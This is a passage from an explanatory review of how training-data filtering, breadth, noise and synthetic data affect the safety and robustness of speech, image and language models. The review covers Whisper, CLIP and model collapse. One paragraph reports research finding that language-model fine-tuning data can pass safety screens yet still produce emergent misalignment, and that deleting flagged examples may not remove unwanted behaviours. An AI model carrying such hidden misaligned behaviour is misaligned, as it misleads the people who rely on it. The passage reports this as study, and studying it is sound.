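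Unsafe images that the filter missed explain little of the 16.6% unsafe output that remained after filtering. When the researchers kept only images that four safety classifiers all labeled safe, unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They suggest that the generator can combine elements from individually safe pictures into an unsafe one. With the original filter, replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained for safety lowered unsafe output to 9.6%. The main training images were machine-made. A model trained on filtered real photographs produced more unsafe images, at 23.1%.

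The effect also varied by category. Nudity and sexual content increased with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. This difference resembles the distinction between knowledge and propensities. A model needs specific visual knowledge to draw a naked body, whereas a scene is often hateful because of how ordinary elements are combined.

Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on attractive images that all four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, and the models' ranking stayed the same. In the model with 0% unsafe training images, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the gap between that model and the one with 9.6% narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which made it easier to produce images that the classifiers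 call unsafe.

A related problem in language models is that training data can pass a safety screen and still cause misbehaviour, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. Deleting examples of a bad habit from the data may also fail to remove the habit. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning data whose answers came from another model, and traced two unwanted behaviours largely to that model. Having a different model answer some small sets of prompts removed the behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not.

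## Do models trained on broad, noisy data cope better with new conditions?

Models trained on broad, noisy data usually cope better with new conditions, but the benefit comes from the breadth rather than the noise. In speech and image recognition, which have the clearest experiments, varied recordings and pictures made models more robust, while wrong transcripts made them worse. Removing the errors while keeping the variety is difficult, because a filter that drops recordings a model transcribes badly will remove people talking in noisy cafés as well as bad transcripts.

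### Speech from the open web

LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, was long a central benchmark for English speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. By 2015 a system had reached 5.3% on LibriSpeech, against 5.8% for people, and the best later result was 1.4%. But *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on recordings from other sources.

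Their alternative was Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. They trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio that came with transcripts, about 700 times as much as LibriSpeech contains. They then tested it on standard datasets without using any of those datasets' own training data. The table compares one version of Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a LibriSpeech-trained model that had the same error rate on LibriSpeech itself:

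| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear readings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Common Voice (volunteers using their own microphones) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphone) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 tests other than the first | 29.3% | 12.8% |

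On those 13 tests, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. This is a large gain in effective robustness, since the two models did equally well on LibriSpeech. Whisper also coped better with noise. Many models did better than Whisper on LibriSpeech recordings with very little added noise, but all of them did worse than Whisper when pub chatter brought the signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels.

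The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because Whisper also had a different design and far more transcribed speech. The amount of data mattered. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on a random 3,405 hours of the data, its average error on 12 English tests was 30.5%, no better than that of wav2vec 2.0 trained on a similar set. With 54,486 hours the error fell to 10.9%, and with the full dataset to 9.9%. A small sample of varied speech was therefore not enough, but most of the benefit in English came from the first tenth of the data.

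### What Whisper's makers removed

Radford and colleagues reasoned that variety in audio quality, but not in transcript quality, makes a model more robust, so they aimed their filters mainly at the transcripts.

They removed transcripts that other speech recognisers had probably produced, since training on these could make the model imitate those systems. Such transcripts are often entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, or never contain a comma. They also dropped pairs in which the audio and transcript were in different languages, unless the transcript was in English, in which case they kept the pair as an example of translation. Finally, they removed near-duplicate transcripts.

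After training a first model, the researchers calculated its error rate on each source of data. They then inspected sources by hand, starting with large ones that had high error rates, and found transcripts that were incomplete or out of sync with the audio. They used the error rates only to choose which sources to inspect first. The Kenyan speech project followed a similar rule, removing invalid examples rather than difficult ones.

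None of these steps was meant to remove accented speech, background noise or recordings from poor microphones. The team also kept some stretches without speech so that Whisper could learn to recognize when there was nothing to transcribe.

### Repairing two million hours

OpenAI didn't release Whisper's training data, so outsiders couldn't test what its filters had contributed. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, built an open counterpart from 3 million hours of English audio. After cutting the recordings into segments and removing pairs that weren't in English, they had about 2 million hours. They trained the smallest Whisper design, with 39 million parameters, on this collection and on filtered versions of it:

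| Filter | Hours kept | Share kept | Average error on 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 2,010,000 | 100% | 37.2% |
| No transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1,368,000 | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| No transcripts with repeated lines | 1,208,000 | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| No repeated lines or capitals | 1,140,000 | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| No repeated lines, capitals or lower case | 944,000 | 47.0% | 22.6% |
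| Uploaded transcript must roughly match a machine's | 909,000 | 45.2% | 20.7% |

OpenAI's own Whisper model of this size had an average error of 20.1%, so training on 2 million hours of varied speech with poor transcripts gave a much worse result than training on Whisper's filtered data. Repeated lines, which are common in automatic captions and can misalign the text with the audio, did the most damage. Removing transcripts that contained them cut the error by 14.5 points but also removed two-fifths of the audio.

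The last filter compares the transcript that came with a recording to one produced by a machine. Machine transcripts contain mistakes, but they usually follow what was said, so a large disagreement suggests that the uploaded text belongs to something else. Ngo and colleagues dropped a whole document if the two versions differed by more than 50%, and a single segment if they differed by more than 70%. These limits are lenient enough that recordings of a speaker whose words the machine often mistranscribes could still pass.

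Filtering can also remove too much data. After Ngo and colleagues had filtered out repeated lines and capitals, removing lower-case transcripts as well discarded another 196,000 hours and raised the error by 0.7 points. They did not apply that filter to their final dataset of 1 million hours. The smallest model trained on this dataset had an average error of 20.5%, and the largest had 12.6%, close to the 12.2% of the first large Whisper model.

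Removing half the audio did little harm at this scale. In a separate test, a 74-million-parameter model was trained for the same total time on either 50,000 or 1 million hours of the filtered data. Using twenty times as much data lowered the average error by only 2.1 points. But the filter comparisons report only averages and use only the smallest model, which benefited most from curation. They don't show which speakers had higher error after the filter removed half the data.

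Ngo and colleagues also compared their web data with OWSM-Eng, a mixture of academic speech datasets, keeping the total amount of training equal. OWSM-Eng includes training data from many of the test datasets, which gives it an advantage on those tests. On CHiME-6 and CORAAL, the two test datasets from which OWSM-Eng has no training data, the models trained on web data made fewer errors than the OWSM-Eng trend predicted.

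A mixture of existing datasets can still produce a robust model. Ngo and colleagues report results for a speech recogniser from the chip company NVIDIA. Radford and colleagues describe it as trained on such a mixture. Its error rate averaged 11.3% on the 14 tests, compared with 12.1% for the second large Whisper model, and it also did better on CORAAL (13.5% against 16.2%). Some of the tests probably share a source with NVIDIA's training data, and Whisper did better on all seven sets of long recordings in the earlier study. Even so, NVIDIA's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that noisy transcripts are themselves useful.

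### How strict should the filter be?

Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, measured the effect of making a filter stricter. They collected 90,000 hours of Japanese speech from the internet, trained a model on all of it, and then had the model transcribe its own training data. For each clip they calculated the character error rate, which compares the model's output with the original transcript character by character. A quarter of the clips had an error rate of 2.9% or less, while over 3 million of the 72 million had a rate of at least 100%, a sign that the transcript had nothing to do with the audio.

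They then continued training on only the clips below a cut-off. Cut-offs between 20% and 40% worked best, lowering the error rate by up to 6.4% of its previous value. Cut-offs of 10% or less helped little, even though those transcripts were presumably the cleanest.

Matsuura and Mimura warn that removing correctly labelled clips because a model transcribed them wrongly can leave a dataset of easy speech and a less robust model. In one of their examples, translated from Japanese, a speaker says "using lightly grilled sardine" and the transcript is correct, but the model outputs "starting" instead of "sardine". That gives a character error rate of 11.5%, so a 10% cut-off would delete the clip.

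Another of their experiments supports this. They took a model already improved with the 30% cut-off and fine-tuned it on 500,000 clips from below various cut-offs. They tested it on people talking in cafés and museums and beside roads:

| Cut-off | Error after training on random clips | Error after training on clips that sound like the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the model's transcript matched perfectly) | 38.4% | 37.9% |
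| 10% | 37.3% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 36.8% | 35.7% |
| 30% | 36.7% | 35.3% |

Without this last stage of training, the error was about 37%. Training on random clips that the model could already transcribe perfectly made it worse at noisy speech. Every row used the same number of clips, so a shortage of data can't be the reason. The differences are small, but this is some of the most direct evidence that a strict filter can reduce robustness.

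A strict filter worked well for Finnish. Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*, started with 2.1 million hours of radio, television and online broadcasts. Removing silence, music and other non-speech left 1.2 million hours, and removing repeats left 890,000. They then ran an existing speech recogniser on each clip and averaged the logarithm of the probability it gave each character in its transcript. They kept the 471,000 hours of clips that averaged at least −0.1, or a typical probability of about 90% per character.

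Models trained on these clips made 3% to 7% fewer errors than models trained on a larger set filtered only by language. The strictest of the five cut-offs the team tried was consistently the best.

The two studies used different kinds of training, which may explain why they disagree. Matsuura and Mimura's model learned from transcripts throughout. Getman and colleagues first trained theirs on sound alone, then used 4,600 hours of transcribed speech to turn it into a recogniser. The first stage had no transcripts, so their filter couldn't remove wrong ones. It mostly removed unclear audio and other languages, and left nearly half a million hours of varied broadcasts.

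Getman and colleagues also compared their models with earlier ones of the same design trained on 158,000 hours of mostly clean talk radio. The new models did about as well on parliamentary debates and everyday speech, the types of speech in the transcribed data. On a test of radio broadcasts, they made 9.5% to 12.8% fewer errors. But those broadcasts come from the same archive as the new training audio, so some of the gain may come from that shared source. On FLEURS, a separate set of sentences read aloud, the improvement was only 2% to 6%.

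### Accents and dialects

On CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, Whisper made less than half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0, so its broad training data helped. But its 16.2% error rate there is still six times its rate on LibriSpeech. Part of that gap comes from the difference between interview speech and careful reading, rather than from dialect.

Arabic is a clearer test because its spoken dialects differ greatly from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents. For *To Distill or Not to Distill?*, Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed (2024) had native speakers transcribe 13 hours of television drama in five dialects. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 9.7% on the standard Arabic in FLEURS, but its rate on the dialects ranged from 43.6% for Jordanian to 101.9% for Algerian. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words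 count as errors.) Dialect may not explain the whole difference, since television drama also has music and theatrical speech, but a model that scores very well on FLEURS can still be nearly useless to an Algerian speaker.

Some of the mistakes seem to come from bad transcripts in the training data. Whisper sometimes replaced dialect words with their standard Arabic equivalents. Waheed and colleagues suspect that the training data included dialect shows with standard Arabic subtitles. A check that audio and text are in the same language would not remove those subtitles, because both are Arabic. The models also sometimes wrote "subscribe to the channel" when nobody had said it, probably because captions on online videos contain that phrase over music or noise.

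These errors are more common in dialect speech. Subtitles in standard Arabic are accurate for a newsreader but wrong for a character speaking Yemeni Arabic, so a dataset can contain plenty of dialect speech and still train a model to transcribe it wrongly.

Whisper's training set supposedly contained 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Most of this was English speech with English captions that the language detector had mislabelled as Welsh, and Whisper translated Welsh much worse than the number of hours would suggest. Radford and colleagues found that, across languages, the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in transcribed speech, so mislabelled hours matter more when a language has few hours to begin with.

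Waheed and colleagues also tested how strictly to filter Whisper-generated transcripts when using them to train smaller Arabic models. They dropped any transcript whose error rate, measured against a human transcript, was above a cut-off. An 80% cut-off, which removed about 28% of the clips, gave the best overall results on the standard and dialect tests. A 20% cut-off came close, and 10% was worse than 20%. As in the Japanese study, it helped to remove the worst transcripts but not to keep only the near-perfect ones. On the five dialects, their best small model had an average error of 56.9%, against about 68% for the version of Whisper it had learned from.

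### How CLIP learns from captions

Image recognition has better experiments on the causes of robustness, because researchers have taken apart the training of CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. CLIP has two parts. One turns an image into an embedding and the other does the same for a caption. During training, the model gets a batch of image-caption pairs and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. If uᵢ is the embedding of image i, vⱼ that of caption j, and τ a scale factor that the model also learns, the loss for image i is

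−ln [ exp(τ uᵢ · vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ uᵢ · vⱼ) ].

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption. In an invented batch of three, a photograph of a payphone might have a scaled similarity of 3 to its own caption and 1 and 0 to the other two. The probability is then e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 84%, and the loss is 0.17. The model also does the reverse, choosing the right image for each caption.

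To classify a new picture, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. Nobody has to sort the training images into classes, so almost any captioned picture on the web can serve as training data. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million such pictures.

CLIP was unusually robust. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a remade version of the ImageNet test set, but CLIP lost only about 6.

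### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues examined five differences between CLIP and ordinary image classifiers that might explain this: the size of the training set, the kinds of image in it, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the loss function.

Earlier studies had already ruled out size, since shrinking a dataset at random doesn't change effective robustness.

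To test the role of language, the researchers found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift was roughly the same for both models, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with the language component of OpenAI's finished model raised the new model's accuracy, but not its robustness relative to that accuracy.

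They also tried more than a hundred ways of wording the prompts, including putting random words around the class name. Some wordings seemed to increase effective robustness, but only because they made the model much less accurate. Mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect, since guessing does equally badly on every test. Models trained on ImageNet with several loss functions related to CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness either.

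To test the remaining explanation, the images themselves, Fang and colleagues trained a model on about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures without using the captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. Captions therefore seem to help mainly by making it practical to use a wider range of images.

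The experiments also separate the effect of clean text from that of varied images. Replacing the messy Flickr captions with "a photo of a" and the class name raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, but the model still had no more effective robustness than an ordinary classifier. Cleaner captions improved the model overall, but making it more robust at a given accuracy required a different set of images.

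### What does "diverse" mean?

The training distribution could explain CLIP's robustness in different ways. CLIP might learn more general features from varied images, or its training data might simply contain pictures like those in the tests. Web images include sketches, paintings and cartoons, which are rare in ImageNet. Two popular robustness tests consist of such pictures, with black-and-white sketches in ImageNet-Sketch and art and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

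In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation by removing web images that closely resembled the test pictures. They deduplicated LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, to about 200 million image-caption pairs and combined it with ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was more similar to the test picture than that image was. This left the web data no closer to any test picture than ImageNet's training set was.

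Removing the close matches to six tests at once cut 12.4 million images, about 6% of the collection. CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 67.9% on ImageNet-R. On the other tests it fell by about one point or less, except for one where it rose slightly. When only the matches to ImageNet-Sketch were removed, the model still got 44.8% of the sketches right, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

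A year later, an overlapping team removed the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. They counted a picture as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They used these labels to train classifiers, which picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION. The table shows average accuracy for CLIP models trained on 57 million images each, after the team had also removed misplaced pictures from the tests:

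| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained only on natural images were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random sample. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million images as with 57 million, so collecting more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. On shifts between different kinds of photograph, such as unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, the natural-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on the whole mixture.

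The two results are consistent because the 2023 experiment left most renditions in the training data. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the team removed very similar sketches but kept sketches of other animals and objects. By the 2024 classifiers' estimates, three-quarters to four-fifths of the original renditions remained after this pruning, or at least 11 million pictures. CLIP needed to have trained on sketches, though not on near-copies of the test sketches.

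Diversity in this sense means covering the conditions a model will meet, not every example, and it needn't take much data. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions, such as drawings, to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so features learned from photographs evidently carried over once the model had some drawings to connect them to.

The table also shows how curation can hide a problem. A team that considered drawings low-quality and kept only photographs would raise its score on natural images from 37.0% to 39.7%. It would have no reason to suspect a problem unless it also tested on drawings.

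### Can later training fill the gaps?

A team might hope to add what broad pretraining left out by fine-tuning. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that fine-tune CLIP on several kinds of image, such as sketches and product photographs, so that it will work on another kind. Before fine-tuning, they measured each test image's "alignment", meaning how close the image's embedding was to the embedding of its correct label.

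Alignment before fine-tuning strongly predicted accuracy afterwards, which ranged from close to zero for the least aligned images to nearly perfect for the most aligned. Having a similar picture in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor, which suggests that the model also needs to have learned to connect such pictures with the right words.

All the methods tested did poorly on badly aligned images, and newer methods were no better than older ones. On well-aligned images, some methods did better than a model trained directly on the target kind of image. Some images with very low alignment may have wrong labels, which would make the methods look worse than they are. But the results give little support for pretraining on a narrow dataset and relying on fine-tuning with other kinds of image to make up for the narrowness.

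### Do image filters reduce breadth?

Good filters make image models more robust on the usual tests. The best evidence comes from DataComp, a competition in which all teams select data from the same pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and use the same training procedure and 38 tests, so only their choice of data differs.

A common filter keeps captioned images whose image and text an existing CLIP model rates as similar. This removes pairs with unrelated captions, but it also favours images with the caption printed on them, such as posters, which contribute little to training. Better filters correct for this or combine several scores.

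Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, instead trained a filter directly on the kind of task they wanted CLIP to do well. A scoring model gives each pair in a batch a weight, and a CLIP model takes one training step using those weights. They then measure the updated model's loss on labelled examples from tasks such as ImageNet, and adjust the scoring model to lower that loss, so that it gives more weight to pairs that helped. Their best version uses this procedure to combine 12 existing scores. It then draws pairs at random, with probabilities based on the combined score, and penalises pairs that have already been drawn to make repeats less likely.

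| Filter | ImageNet | Shifted versions of ImageNet | Matching images and captions | All 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption match and similarity to ImageNet | 30.5% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 32.8% |
| Best earlier combination | 38.1% | 31.0% | 28.4% | 37.8% |
| Shechter and Carmon, weaker penalty on repeats | 40.1% | 31.1% | 29.2% | 37.5% |
| Shechter and Carmon, stronger penalty on repeats | 39.5% | 30.9% | 31.0% | 37.8% |

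From the first row to the second, better filtering raised ImageNet accuracy by 7.6 points and accuracy on the shifted versions by 6.7, roughly as the usual linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy would predict. At the same rate, the next 2-point gain on ImageNet would have come with a gain of about 1.8 points under shift. The actual gain under shift was 0.1 points, and the average over all 38 tests fell slightly.

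Fitting the filter to ImageNet may be one reason. Repetition may be another, because some pairs appeared up to 56 times in the selected data. The stronger penalty spread training over more pairs. It lowered the ImageNet score by 0.6 points but raised the score for matching images with captions by 1.8 points. Chance could account for some of these small differences.

The 2023 experiment on close matches also used a filter fitted to tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the LAION images least similar to six ImageNet-based tests, leaving 100 million. A CLIP model trained on these performed roughly as well as one trained on twice as many. They suggest that the deleted images acted like noise. But they also found that deleting the images *most* similar to one of these tests lowered scores on ImageNet-based tests and not on other tasks, so different tasks seem to depend on different parts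 of the data. Images that act like noise for ImageNet-based tests could be useful for other tasks.

English-only filtering raises the same concern. It lowered every score in the small comparison by Fang and colleagues described in the first section. Their other results include two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, one trained on the full Flickr text with the English filter (26.5%) and one trained on only the titles without it (26.2%). The unfiltered model did better on all five shifted tests, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. This would be consistent with the filter slightly reducing robustness, but the gaps are tiny and the two models trained on different text.

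The filter also removed images with English captions. About 90% of the captions were in English, but when the researchers used titles alone, the filter kept only 43% of the images. Software probably can't identify the language of many short titles, so the filter drops images for reasons unrelated to what they show.

Where captions really are in other languages, the loss is likely to be greater for pictures from places where people don't write in English. All the shifted tests in Fang and colleagues' comparison use ImageNet's classes, so a model could recognise sketched dogs and oddly placed chairs as well as before even if it had become worse at recognising a market stall in Dakar.

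## Does synthetic data fill gaps in a dataset or widen them?

Synthetic data usually widens gaps in a dataset when it replaces real data, because a model's output tends to contain fewer unusual cases than the data it learned from. Adding it to real data often improves average results, but fills gaps reliably only if developers deliberately generate or select less typical examples.

### How rare cases vanish

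Suppose a rare skin disease appears in 0.1% of a large collection of medical photographs. A random sample of 1,000 photographs has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including none that show the disease. An image generator trained on such a sample can't learn what the disease looks like, and neither can a second generator trained only on the first one's output.

A disease that survives the first round can still vanish later. Suppose that each generator copies the proportions in its training sample perfectly, and that the next one trains on 1,000 of its images:

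| Rounds of sampling | Chance that the disease has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The disease's average share across many such chains of generators stays at 0.1% even when most of the chains have lost it, because it becomes more common in the few where it survives.

According to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), only one kind of case is left after enough rounds of this process. The chance that it is any given kind equals that kind's original share, so the skin disease would eventually vanish from 99.9% of chains. Real models also make errors, which can speed up the loss or add cases that never existed. Shumailov and colleagues call the whole process model collapse.

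Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The model generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage of its training data, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced text about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

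In one respect the experiment was harsher than the skin disease example, because its models searched for likely continuations instead of sampling at random, which favours typical text from the start.

### Adding instead of replacing

Developers don't normally delete their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. In each round, they either replaced the existing data with new synthetic data or added the synthetic data to everything collected before. Loss on test stories rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they added to it.

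A linear model shows why. Each round introduces random error, which the next model learns as if it were real. If synthetic data replace the old data, these errors add up, so the total squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so it contributes 1/i² as much squared error as the first round. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

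The accumulated dataset is also larger, which could be the real reason for the improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which purely synthetic data replace the old data but the dataset grows at the same rate. The table gives the approximate squared error in each case, as a multiple of the first model's:

| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
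| Synthetic data replace the old data | 10 | 100 |
| The same, with a growing dataset | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Synthetic data join the old data | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

A larger synthetic dataset slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The language models behaved the same way.

Rare cases can disappear even when average error stays limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. Error still rose when data accumulated, although much more slowly than when data was replaced. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories.

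The language experiment was a weak test of rare cases too, because its original "real" data were stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written at a kindergarten reading level, which probably include few rare cases. Accumulation also can't supply anything the original dataset lacked, such as a skin disease that doesn't appear in the first 1,000 photographs.

### Does collapse still matter?

In some studies that mix real and synthetic data, a small share of synthetic data does serious damage, while in others collapse is mild or absent, as *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

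Part of the disagreement is over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

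Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the accumulation study, think a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely. They expect models to lose some rare real data, but don't know how much or how quickly. They also calculate that the number of rounds needed for total collapse, in which only one kind of case remains, grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. For a web-sized dataset, this would mean training trillions of models.

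This is reassuring about total collapse but much less so about rare cases. The skin disease had a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however long total collapse would have taken. A larger dataset protects cases that appear in it many times, but some cases will always appear only once or twice.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

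Counting the examples of a rare class may not reveal the damage. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators on small pictures of clothing and bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the real data.

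The researchers had randomly altered some of the synthetic pictures before reusing them. This pushed pictures of other things into the "bag" region and scattered the real-looking bags away from its centre. A class grows when more pictures enter its region than leave it, so it can grow even as its best examples disappear. Each training set mixed fresh real pictures with synthetic ones but contained only 128 examples in total, so the size of the effect may differ in large datasets.

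### When selection makes collapse worse

Discarding bad synthetic examples before the next round works if the person or program choosing them has good information about the real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without that information, as at a hospital that can compare synthetic scans only with its own patients' scans.

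If each round of generation keeps only the examples closest to a fixed target, variety provably shrinks towards zero, even when the data accumulate. The kept examples pull the average towards the target, and the next model generates more examples near the target. The predicted decline is fast at first and then slow.

They tested this with image generators on three datasets. In each of ten rounds they generated four times as many images as they needed and selected a quarter to add to the pool, using a reference set with a skewed mix of classes. The table shows recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover:

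| How the researchers selected images | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centre of the reference images | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| To match the spread of the reference images | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Using references combined from several data holders | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Selecting the images closest to the centre greatly reduced variety on CIFAR-10, but did better than random selection on the other two datasets. A narrow reference is therefore risky but not always harmful. The combined reference worked best on all three datasets. It comes from a method that lets several organisations build a shared reference without exchanging raw data.

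These conditions were also harsher than those Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, because the accumulated pool never included the original real images. Keeping real data in training would give a team some protection against a badly chosen filter.

### Rephrased pages and textbooks

Language-model developers mostly use synthetic text from an existing model in a single round of training rather than over many successive rounds. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models to find out how much of this text helps. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used 200 billion tokens.

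Kang and colleagues mixed unfiltered web text with each of three kinds of synthetic text and measured loss on English text from other sources. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clear, well-organised English, rewriting them as questions and answers, or writing new textbook chapters from keywords found on the web.

| Synthetic text | Result when used alone | Best share of a mixture |
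|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in clear English | No better than web text | About 30% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better than web text | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A mixture with one-third textbook text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbook text did worse than web text alone.

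The 30% figure is approximate. The detailed search included shares of 20% and 50% but nothing in between, and the main experiments used 33% and 67%. A safer conclusion is that the best share of rephrased text was well above zero and below half.

The comparison also favours rephrasing because the web text was unfiltered. Rewriting messy pages in clear English provides some of the same improvement in quality as filtering, so the gain over well-filtered text could be smaller.

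Rephrased text probably works better because it keeps the subjects of the original pages. A rewritten page about an obscure village is still about that village, whereas a synthetic textbook chapter depends on what the generator learned in training. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower vocabulary in synthetic text. But the web text, which had the widest vocabulary and matched the test text most closely, didn't give the best results, so word coverage can't be the only thing that matters.

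A stronger generator didn't solve the problem. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement. For pages rewritten in clear English, the largest model's text was consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

Kang and colleagues measured average loss, so their results can't show whether the mixtures helped with rare subjects or unusual writing. They also studied only one round of training. Their results count against the claim that any synthetic text makes a model worse, but they don't rule out a gradual decline over many rounds.

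### Do the gains survive a fresh test?

Synthetic textbooks and exercises resemble exam questions, so training on them could raise benchmark scores more than it improves a model's ability. Researchers can check for this by writing a new test of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

Some families of models scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones, including Microsoft's Phi models, which had trained largely on synthetic text. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Mistral's models also scored lower on the new problems, although they weren't known for synthetic training data, so the comparison doesn't show that synthetic text caused the drop. Another possible cause is test questions that leaked into the training data, and quality filters can increase their share of it.

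A new version of a test can reveal whether a model memorised the original questions, but it can't show how the model handles problems in another format or on another subject. Testing that requires out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

### Generated or collected images?

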